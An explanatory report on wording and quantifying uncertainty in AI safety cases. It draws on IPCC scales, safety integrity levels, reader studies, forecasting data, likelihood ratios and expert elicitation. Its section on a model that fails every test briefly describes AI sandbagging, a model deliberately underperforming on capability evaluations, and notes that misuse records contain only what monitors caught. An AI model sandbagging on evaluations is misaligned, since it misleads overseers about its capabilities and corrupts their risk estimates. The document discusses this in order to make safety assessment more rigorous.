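These rules cover six of the nine combinations. The other three, such as medium evidence with medium agreement, have no specific rule. A separate list in the guidance sets out what authors should report based on how much is known about a variable, from only the evidence and agreement ratings when scientists barely understand it to a full probability distribution when one is available. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a distribution or a numerical range to a likelihood word whenever there is enough information.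 A likelihood should normally rest on high or very high confidence, in which case authors need not mention the confidence level, so a careful reader who sees "very likely" on its own can infer that the finding is well supported.

Authors must also write a traceable account, which describes the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so the guidance suggests that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. Doing this would have revealed that the members of Kent's board disagreed about Yugoslavia.

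The evidence and agreement ratings would be useful in a safety case if reviewers also recorded whether the people who agree relied on the same source. Climate authors can look for agreement across a large literature by separate research groups. If five employees of an AI company read the same test report and all find it convincing, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. A reviewer could rate this as "limited evidence, high agreement", but should add that all five relied on the same report.

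The two scales were less distinct in the IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007. Confidence levels had numbers too, and "very high confidence" meant at least 9 chances in 10 of being correct. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), one working group combined confidence and likelihood while another mainly used likelihood. The 2010 guidance removed the numbers from the confidence scale and told readers not to interpret it as a probability.

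The IPCC had not changed this system in its current, seventh assessment cycle by February 2026. Specialists wrote the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop that month, and the panel has not endorsed it. It still bases confidence on evidence and agreement and cites the 2010 guidance. A review of the panel's general procedures is due. One aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessments. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, propose a framework that would base confidence statements on such reviews in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*.

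There are reasons to revise the IPCC's scales. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between evidence and agreement, and between confidence and likelihood, remain unclear. If IPCC authors struggle with these distinctions after years of guidance, reviewers of AI safety cases should expect the same difficulty.

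### Safety integrity levels

Safety engineers work with much smaller probabilities. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for a safety function, such as an automatic valve that shuts when a tank is too full. If the function has to act no more than about once a year, the level sets the average probability that it will fail when needed. If it acts more often or runs continuously, the level sets the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

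| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Tests without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | about 30,000 |

The last column, which is not part of the standard, gives the number of realistic, independent tests needed for a function at the upper limit of the band to have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Each level needs about ten times as many tests as the one below.

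Engineers choose a level by working backwards from a tolerable rate of harm. Suppose a tank would overflow once in 10 years without the valve, and the operator can tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed (0.05%), which requires SIL 3.

Showing that the valve has reached SIL 3 is harder. For wear and breakage, engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of similar parts. They can't look up such a rate for a software mistake, because it will cause the same failure whenever the right conditions arise. For these faults, the standard instead recommends methods of design, checking and testing that are more demanding at higher levels. A supplier that has followed the methods for SIL 3 may describe its software as SIL 3.

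Felix Redmill, in *Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), warned against reading such a description as a measured failure rate. The level begins as a target, and following the prescribed methods shows how developers tried to reach it but doesn't show that they succeeded. John McDermid also argued, in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), that engineers had little evidence that the methods prescribed for a level would deliver the corresponding failure rate, so a safety argument needed evidence about the particular product.

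Nobody can run 30,000 realistic tests of every safety function, so other evidence is needed, and good methods surely prevent some faults. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft engines are safe to deploy because of the engineering decisions made throughout development, and that release tests are only one part of the argument. This is a good reason to count the methods as evidence. How much they count depends on how much they reduce the failure rate, and a claimed tenfold reduction per level needs failure records to support it. Without those records, showing that software was built with SIL 3 methods does not establish that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

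The same substitution could occur in AI safety. A developer might define a level of safeguards for its most capable models, install everything on the list and report that the risk is acceptable. Even if the list is sensible, the level shows only which safeguards are in place unless someone has established how they affect the risk. Feakins and colleagues also oppose Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators could turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because fixed rules would remove the flexibility that is the main reason for using safety cases.

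### The scales at a 0.1% threshold

Suppose a company will deploy a model only if the probability of a catastrophe is at most 0.1%. The table shows how each scale describes an acceptable risk of 0.05%, a risk of 0.5% (five times the limit) and a risk of 3% (thirty times the limit). The table uses only the probability bands from the integrity levels, because a catastrophe during a deployment differs from a valve failing when needed.

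| Scale | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | No word | No word | Almost certainly not |
| ICD 203 | No word | No word | Almost no chance |
| PHIA | Remote chance | Remote chance | Remote chance |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Integrity levels | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |

Only the integrity levels put the acceptable risk and the risk that is five times too high in different ranges. On the IPCC scale, "exceptionally unlikely" covers probabilities up to 1%, ten times the threshold, and "remote chance" on the British yardstick goes up to 5%, fifty times the threshold. *A new approach for imprecise probabilities* (2024) modifies the IPCC scale so that its ranges adjoin, but the lowest range is 0–2%, which still includes both risks.

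People built these scales for other questions, so none of this is a fault in them. A minister who asks whether a neighbouring country will invade rarely needs to distinguish 0.05% from 0.5%, but the person who has to approve the deployment does.

A reviewer can avoid this difficulty by putting the small number in the claim and using the verbal scale to rate the claim. For example, they could write that it is "very likely" on the IPCC scale (at least 90% probable) that the chance of catastrophe is no more than 0.1%. This is clearer, but it doesn't show that the overall risk is acceptable. Suppose the reviewer's probability is exactly 90%, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.19%, nearly twice the limit. Even at 99%, the lowest value for "virtually certain", it is about 0.11%. The claim therefore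 has to set a limit below the acceptable risk. If it sets 0.05% and the reviewer is 99% confident in it, the overall risk is about 0.06%.

### Choosing the ranges

A scale for safety cases should have a boundary between labels at each threshold that matters, so that no label covers both an acceptable and an unacceptable risk. If a company's thresholds are 1% for one harm, 0.1% for a worse one and 0.01% for the worst, boundaries at powers of ten will serve all three. A boundary at the threshold can tempt a reviewer who estimates 0.11% to choose the label for risks below 0.1%. Recording the estimate beside the label makes this easier to notice.

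Ranges that each span a factor of ten also fit the way evidence changes small probabilities. Moving from 1% to 0.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10, roughly the same as moving from 10% to 1%. Crossing the ICD 203 range for "roughly even chance", from 45% to 55%, takes a ratio of only 1.5, while crossing "almost no chance", from 1% to 5%, takes more than 5. Ranges of equal width in percentage points would therefore take very different amounts of evidence to cross, with the most needed at the extremes, where safety cases need the finest distinctions.

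Adding more ranges is useful only if people can distinguish between them using the evidence, as Kent found with his eleven phrases. A reviewer can't use a label for "below 0.1%" if her doubts about the argument's soundness keep her estimate above that, though the label does show the company what is missing.

Whether ranges should overlap depends on what the labels are for. Nested ranges are enough for a decision that depends on a single limit, such as whether a risk is below 0.1%. Adjoining ranges are better for checking a reviewer's record, because they can reveal labels that are too cautious as well as too bold. Gaps between ranges make neighbouring labels more distinct, but a gap around 0.1% would leave the reviewer with no label for risks close to the limit, where the decision is hardest.

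A second scale for the quality of the evidence is worth having if readers don't count the same doubt twice. If a reviewer has already raised her estimate from 0.05% to 0.5% because the test puzzles may not resemble real attacks, an executive who sees "low confidence" should not raise it again for the same reason. The reviewer can prevent this by writing, "The risk is about 0.5%. This allows for a 5% chance that the puzzles are a poor guide to real attacks, and a trial against live defenders could change the estimate considerably."

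## How people read probability words, and what is lost by using them

An official range fixes what the writer means by a word, but readers may not know the range or may ignore it. The standard example of a misread probability word dates from 1961, decades before American intelligence agencies had official ranges. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told the president in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report to the president, thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable,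 and the invasion failed within days.

The account comes from a 1979 book by Peter Wyden, who found in 1977 that Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. It relies partly on memories of events sixteen years earlier, and nobody can know whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%". Experiments are better evidence of how often such misreadings happen.

### How readers interpret the IPCC's words

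Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences containing probability words from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they could have meant. One group saw only the words. A second could also open the IPCC's table of probability ranges. A third saw the official range beside the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower part of that range.

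| Word | IPCC range | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence didn't include a numerical range, the median reader gave "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely", which was more than three times the official maximum for "very unlikely". A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the range in the sentence reduced the share of readers' best estimates that fell outside it from 53% to 41%.

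The wording of the sentences may explain part of the result for the negative words. To get enough examples, the researchers made four of the six negative sentences by rewriting positive ones, and some became double negatives, such as a claim that it is very unlikely that heat waves will not become more frequent. A reader who loses track of the negatives will give a high number even if she understands "very unlikely".

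Budescu and three colleagues published a much larger survey in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Half the participants could consult the IPCC's table, and the other half saw the official range in the sentence. The third and fourth columns below give the share of estimates that fell inside the official range, as summarized by Budescu (2016) in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. The last column gives the share expected if people picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random.

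| Word | IPCC range | Table available | Range in the sentence | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 38% | 48% | 34% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 19% | 37% | 10% |

Readers who had only the table to help them did little better than chance at recovering the official meaning, but they weren't guessing. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. They understood that the event was probable, but not how probable "very likely" was meant to be.

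The difference between 70% and 90% can matter a good deal in a safety case. In the earlier example, a reviewer called it "very likely" that the chance of catastrophe was no more than 0.1%. She meant 90%, which gave an overall risk of 0.19%. An executive who reads "very likely" as 70% will get 0.37%, nearly twice as much. That mistake errs on the side of caution, but if the reviewer warns that the safeguards are "very likely" to fail, the same executive will underestimate the danger.

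Surprisingly many readers gave answers outside a range printed in front of them. The overlap between the IPCC's ranges may be one cause, since a reader may wonder whether "likely" stops at 90%, but it can't explain why people gave "very likely" a probability below 90%. Budescu's group also suspected motivated reasoning, because interpretations varied with people's beliefs about climate change. Readers were asked what the IPCC meant, but some seem to have let their own opinion of the claim affect their answer. Executives who want to release a model could likewise let that wish affect how they interpret a reviewer's rating.

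Another remedy is to change the ranges to fit the readers. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) develops methods for building a scale from the meanings people already give the words. Budescu reports that a scale built from American answers matched about 40% of British and Australian estimates, compared with 26% for the IPCC's scale. Printing the ranges produced about as large an improvement. However, the new scale works largely by widening the extreme ranges, and a safety reviewer needs them narrower. Few people would naturally take any common phrase to mean "less than one in a thousand".

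### Where to put the range

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. The participants were 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each read eight sentences from intelligence reports in one of four formats. The main measure was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, as a share of the span the two cover together. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 53%, because the two ranges share 10 points of the 19 they cover.

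| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Table of ranges one click away | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The table did little good because only 47% of people opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. A definition of "strong" in an appendix to a safety case will probably have few readers too. The brackets worked much better, but they made the task close to copying, and 18% of best estimates still fell outside a range the reader had just seen. No group saw numbers without words, so the experiment can't show whether the word adds anything once the range is given.

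Context also changes how people read a word. Wintle and colleagues' participants gave "likely" an average of 73% in intelligence sentences, while an earlier survey by Budescu's group found an average of 54% in climate sentences. The two official scales differ, which may account for some of the gap. Wintle and colleagues also cite research showing that interpretations depend on how severe the outcome is. Other research they cite shows that weather forecasters, who learn to attach specific numbers to words, are no more consistent than anyone else when the context changes. Training reviewers on a scale may therefore not be enough. Language also affects interpretation. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's words varied more than British readers' and were further from the official ranges.

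Negative words caused more disagreement than positive ones. The standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* proposes that the IPCC's negative words may also make readers doubt the evidence and the consensus behind a statement. A reviewer can often avoid negative words by writing that the safeguards are "very likely (90–95%) to hold" rather than "very unlikely to fail".

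### How much accuracy rounding loses

Even a reader who knows the scale by heart cannot tell where in a word's range of probabilities the writer's estimate lies. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss of information using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

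The researchers calculated the Brier scores of the original forecasts, then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and scored them again. With three equal categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83%. Bill, the well-calibrated rater in the earlier example, gave 50 claims 96% and another 50 claims 64%. The same replacement changes his ratings to 83% and 50% and raises his Brier score from 0.134 to 0.152, which is 13% worse.

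Each number of categories matched a way that analysts express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we assess" imply only that a statement is more likely true than false, so they give two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence give three. Friedman and colleagues tested two scales with seven categories, one with equal ranges and one with the ranges in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The table gives the median increase in Brier score across questions. Trained groups had an hour's instruction in forecasting and then worked in teams. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year.

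| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained groups | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| All forecasters | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The best forecasters lost the most because their forecasts contained the most information. Their percentage losses are large partly because their original Brier scores were so low. If a superforecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 17% raises the score about seventyfold, to 0.028, which is still good. Such increases also explain why superforecasters' average loss when rounding to three categories, 236%, is so much larger than the median.

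Seven categories with narrow ranges at both ends, like the official ones, preserved nearly all the accuracy, while three categories lost much more. So a verbal scale can work well, as long as it has enough categories in the right places and readers know what they mean.

Most of the superforecasters' loss came at the ends of the scale. Rounding to seven equal categories made their median score 32% worse for forecasts below 14% or above 86%, but only 1% worse for those near 50%. Among forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median score by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. About a fifth of all forecasts were 0% or 100%, and rounding made those that turned out wrong less extreme. An overconfident rater may therefore do better with a coarse scale, but a good rater needs a fine scale most for the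 very small probabilities that matter in safety cases.

In one respect, the experiment understates what is lost by using words, because it assumes that every reader converts a word into exactly the right midpoint. Budescu's and Wintle's participants were far from doing so. On the other hand, all of the forecasters gave numbers, so the data can't show how people who think in words would have done. The questions also closed 76 days after a forecast on average. The finest scale considered was whole percentages, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

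### The case for words

Words remain popular with people whose job is to communicate uncertainty. Dhami and Mandel (2021) note in *Words or numbers?* that intelligence organisations adopted policies on communicating probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, and that nearly all chose standardised language.

The usual reason for avoiding numerical probabilities is that they suggest false precision. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues quote a textbook question about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. In the tournament, erasing such differences made the forecasts less accurate on average, so the differences in conviction contained information. The forecasters also didn't claim absurd precision. Three-quarters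 of their forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, though they could choose numbers in between.

A reviewer who can't justify 86% can write 80–90%. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* supports this compromise. Participants tended to use words for some kinds of uncertainty, including doubt from lack of knowledge, but this tendency was much weaker when the words and numbers were equally precise. People therefore seem to want words largely because words let them be vague, which a numerical range also does.

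Reluctance to state numbers may also fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011, in which analysts added a score out of ten to their words, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Some resisted at first because a number might look like a scientific measurement. Barnes, who ran the trial, reports that they got used to it and that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments. This is one manager's account of his own unit, but it describes people who had to use the method at work, whereas most of the engineers who objected to numerical confidence in Diemert and colleagues' interviews had never tried it on a real system.

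Probability words can also suggest what to do. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and that numbers did the reverse. "There is some chance that the safeguards will fail" sounds like a warning, while "it is doubtful that the safeguards will fail" sounds like reassurance, and both could describe a 20% risk. An implied recommendation is useful if the reviewer's job is to recommend a decision. If someone else has to decide, the reviewer may influence the decision without stating a reason. Collins and Mandel also found that neither format consistently made the forecaster seem more credible.

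The best argument against using numbers is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss alongside the Bay of Pigs. Before the launch in January 1986, engineers were seriously worried that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets' joints would not be resilient enough in cold weather. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of unknowns. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, and all seven crew members died.

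The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The record of earlier flights suggested that the shuttle was not extremely dangerous, but it could hardly justify an estimate a thousand times lower than the engineers'. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights before the accident would return safely, so their success was only about 1.3 times as probable on the managers' estimate as on the engineers'.

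In the Challenger case, a bad number won out over a better one, and a demand for evidence behind the managers' figure would have exposed it. But the case also shows that people sometimes need words because they lack the data for a number. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, testified that he could not quantify his concern on the night before the launch because he didn't have the data. He knew only that cold made things worse. A company that listens only to concerns with a probability attached will miss concerns like his. In an assurance case, a reviewer can record such a concern in plain words as a defeater, and the final confidence figure should stay low until someone has dealt with it.

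### From "likely" to "strong"

Nearly all of this research is about likelihood words, so it can't show what probability people attach to "weak", "moderate" or "strong". Readers of those labels also have to work out what the labels measure.

The closest parallel is intelligence analysts' use of confidence levels. The American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a scale of fourteen likelihood terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could see that the agencies disagreed, but not whether the gap was between 95% and 90% or between 95% and 60%. They also couldn't sensibly average the two ratings. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel,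 Dhami and colleagues, 2021) notes that experts often have to combine estimates given in words, though nobody teaches people to do arithmetic with words.

The loss from rounding applies to strength labels if they stand for ranges of confidence, and it is larger for more skilled reviewers. Numbers would only slightly improve the scores of reviewers like the tournament's untrained individuals. With reviewers like the superforecasters, using three labels would discard much of what they know.

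The experiments on presentation probably also apply to strength labels, because people's reluctance to look up a definition depends little on the word being defined. A safety case should therefore give each label's meaning beside it every time it appears, for example "strong (at least 99% confidence that the argument is sound)".

A company could test how its staff read the labels by adapting Wintle and colleagues' method. It would give reviewers and executives the same short arguments with their labels, ask each person privately for a lowest, best and highest probability, and then repeat the questions with the definitions printed. Varying the severity of the harm but not the argument would show whether people read "strong" differently when the stakes are higher. If a language model drafts or grades the company's assessments, the company should give it the same test, because the model may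 use the words differently from the staff even if the staff agree with one another.

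## Rating one piece of evidence

Even with a printed definition of "strong", a reviewer has to decide whether a particular test result meets it. She can start by separating what the test measured from what the developer concludes from it. She then asks how probable the result would be if the developer's claim were true, and how probable if it were false.

### Measured claims and useful claims

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which states what it means for the case. In one of their examples, the measured claim is that tests of some aircraft software ran a specified amount of its code. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines. Such code is hazardous because a fault may cause it to run. The step from the measured claim to the useful claim holds only under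 certain conditions, which the author records in a sideclaim. Here the sideclaim might be that engineers measured coverage on the code the computer executes, not on the source code programmers wrote.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a story from the Second World War to illustrate how evidence can be misread. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines. These figures left out the planes that were shot down, so they showed where a plane could take hits and still return. Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where returning planes had the fewest holes rather than the most. An AI developer's records of misuse have a similar gap, because they contain only the misuse that its monitors caught.

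For a test of dangerous capabilities, the measured claim might be that the model failed ten tasks with specific prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. The useful claim is that the model can't do the kind of work the tasks represent. The measured claim should be almost certain, since anyone can check the records, so nearly all the doubt is about whether the useful claim follows from it.

### Good's measure

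Call the useful claim C and the test result E. The reviewer estimates P(E|C), the probability of the result if the claim is true, and P(E|not C), its probability if the claim is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Good's measure is the logarithm of that ratio:

Good's measure = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

The score is the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 scores 1 and a ratio of 100 scores 2. A ratio of 1 scores 0 because the result was equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Evidence against the claim has a negative score. The combined score of independent pieces of evidence is the sum of their scores.

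Good's measure also equals the logarithm of the reviewer's odds on the claim after she sees the evidence minus the logarithm of her odds before. It shows how much the evidence changed her confidence in the claim, while the posterior, P(C|E), is her probability for the claim after seeing the evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss a measure from the economist John Maynard Keynes, log [P(C|E) / P(C)]. In their example, an expert who is neutral about a claim (50%) becomes confident (90%) after seeing the evidence. Keynes's measure gives 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". But a probability of 50% can at most double, so the measure could not have exceeded 0.30 even if the evidence had proved the claim. Good's measure gives 0.95 for the same change, because the odds rose from 1:1 to 9:1. Good's measure has no such limit, so it is the better choice for rating evidence separately from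 the prior.

Bloomfield and Rushby give two practical reasons for asking about the probability of the evidence. People generally find it easier to judge how likely a concrete observation is, given a claim, than how likely the claim is, given the observation. The reviewer also has to consider what she would expect to see if the claim were false.

She can answer in words. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest representative numbers for a short list of them, including 0.99 for "very confident", 0.1 for "surprised" and 0.01 for "very surprised". Suppose she is very confident that an incapable model would fail the tasks, and would be surprised if a capable model failed them. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.1, or 9.9. If she would be very surprised, the ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99. Adding "very" multiplies the ratio by ten, so she should ask herself whether she would bet at 99 to 1.

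These answers also let her check her other judgments. If she began at 50%, a ratio of 9.9 should take her to about 91%. If she says she is now 99% sure, her answers are inconsistent and she needs to revise at least one of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the posterior by the assessor's confidence in the sideclaim to get her confidence in the useful claim. If the posterior is 91% and she is 95% sure that the test's conditions held, her confidence in the useful claim is 0.91 × 0.95, or about 86%. She must calculate the posterior assuming that the conditions held, because otherwise she counts her doubt about them twice.

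A claim with several parts needs a rating for each part. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that drawing an ace supports the claim that the card is the ace of hearts, because it raises the probability from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. It doesn't support the claim that the card is red, which follows from the first claim but still has a probability of one half. Similarly, low test scores support the claim that a model is incapable and has good safeguards, but only because they support the part about capability.

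### A model that fails every test

Suppose a model fails ten tasks that represent some dangerous kind of work. A model without the ability would certainly fail, so P(E|C) is 1. A dangerous model might also fail if the testers' prompts, tools or training did not bring out its ability. If the reviewer thinks this poor elicitation would happen 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.2, or 5.

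More tasks of the same kind cannot raise that limit. Suppose that with good elicitation a dangerous model would still fail any single task 30% of the time, independently of the others. It then fails all n tasks with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ. The last column of the table shows the ratio a reviewer would get by overlooking the shared flaw and raising the single-task ratio to the nth power.

| Tasks, all failed | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if the reviewer treats the tasks as independent |
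|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 61 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3,700 |

If a dangerous model has failed five tasks, the reason is almost certainly poor elicitation. Such a model would fail a sixth task more than 99% of the time, so a sixth failure adds almost no evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising given both the first piece and the truth of the claim. After a run of successful software tests, they would look for something different, such as an analysis of the code.

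Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, expect poor elicitation to matter just as much in larger calculations. If testers make too little effort or the model sandbags (deliberately underperforms), every risk estimate built on the test results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this problem to matter more than any other parameter.

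Reducing the 20% raises the ratio. If a second team uses different methods and has an independent 20% chance of failing to elicit the ability, the ratio rises to 25. But if 5 percentage points of each team's 20% come from sandbagging that would fool any team, the ratio rises only to about 14, and adding more teams could not raise it above 20. A developer could test its elicitation methods by hiding a known ability in a model and counting how often the testers find it.

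The 20% is not the probability that the model is dangerous. A reviewer who thought the model 90% likely to be dangerous before the tests should still think it 64% likely after a ratio of 5, and one who began at 10% should end at about 2%. Lawyers call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy, and forensic scientists have developed a way of reporting evidence that is meant to avoid it.

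### Words for likelihood ratios

In its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) offers a scale that matches words to likelihood ratios. The last column adds Good's measure in base 10.

| Support for one proposition over the other | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2–10 | 0.3–1 |
| Moderate | 10–100 | 1–2 |
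| Moderately strong | 100–1,000 | 2–3 |
| Strong | 1,000–10,000 | 3–4 |
| Very strong | 10,000–1,000,000 | 4–6 |
| Extremely strong | Over 1,000,000 | Over 6 |

The scientist names two competing propositions, for example that the suspect broke a window and that he was never near it. She then reports how strongly the glass on his coat supports one over the other. She does not give the probability that he is guilty, because the court has other evidence to weigh. A safety reviewer and an executive could divide the work in the same way.

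On this scale, the ten failed tasks give weak support for the claim that the model is incapable. The reviewer who treated them as independent would have called the support strong. To justify that label, the developer would have to show that a dangerous model had at most a 0.1% chance of failing all the tests. This would require much better evidence about elicitation than a longer list of tasks could provide. Geneticists who grade evidence about DNA variants use a much lower threshold for "strong".

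Calling evidence "weak support" for a claim can make readers less confident in the claim. In *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave people a summary of a theft trial that included an expert's testimony. When the expert reported weak support for guilt, readers tended to become less confident that the accused was guilty. This weak evidence effect was clearest when the expert expressed the strength of the evidence in words, and it did not appear when the evidence favoured the accused.

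This probably happens because readers expect a prosecutor to produce something better, and take weak evidence as a sign that nothing better exists. That inference can be sensible in court, but it is a mistake if the reviewer has reported all the evidence and stated its strength correctly. An executive who is 50% sure that a model is incapable should move to 83% after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, but she may drop to 40% if she reads "weak support" as evidence against the claim.

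The participants were students and online volunteers, so nobody knows how large the effect would be among executives. In a follow-up experiment in 2014, Martire's group found that the effect was weaker with numbers than with words, tables or a visual scale. A reviewer could therefore write, "The model failed all ten tasks. This result is about five times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it."

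### Asking experts for the numbers

Somebody has to estimate the chance that a dangerous model would fail a particular set of tests, because it can't be looked up. Structured expert elicitation is a way to collect such estimates while limiting known biases. Its classic form is the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymized answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) adapts it to panels of language models.

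Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone, as the IPCC also advises its authors to do. The experts then discuss their differences and revise their answers, and the organisers combine the results. To reduce overconfidence, the organisers ask each expert for a best guess at every quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident she is that the truth lies between them. They also supply records of past incidents, run short calibration exercises and bring in skilled forecasters to question the experts' reasons. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time effort from people who know both AI and the relevant kind of attack.

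The same group applied the method to nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of these types. They were typically given a benchmark task and asked how likely an attacker would be to complete a step of the attack with an AI system that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates were more spread out for harder tasks. They also varied greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet, but argue that publishing them lets other experts see exactly where they disagree.

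These questions ask the experts to start from a test result and estimate what will happen in the world, which is the reverse of Good's measure. Their answers therefore also depend on what they already believed about cybercrime. To rate the evidence itself, the organisers could keep the procedure and ask, "If the model could do this work, how likely is it that it would still have failed all ten tasks?"

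The organisers would then have to combine the answers correctly. Suppose five experts put the probability that a dangerous model fails the tests at 5%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%. The average is 21%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.8 if an incapable model is certain to fail. Converting each answer to a ratio first gives 20, 10, 5, 5 and 2, which average 8.4. If the organisers trust the experts equally, 4.8 is right, because the probability that a dangerous model fails is then the average of their answers. Averaging the ratios gives too much influence to whoever is most sure that the tests work.

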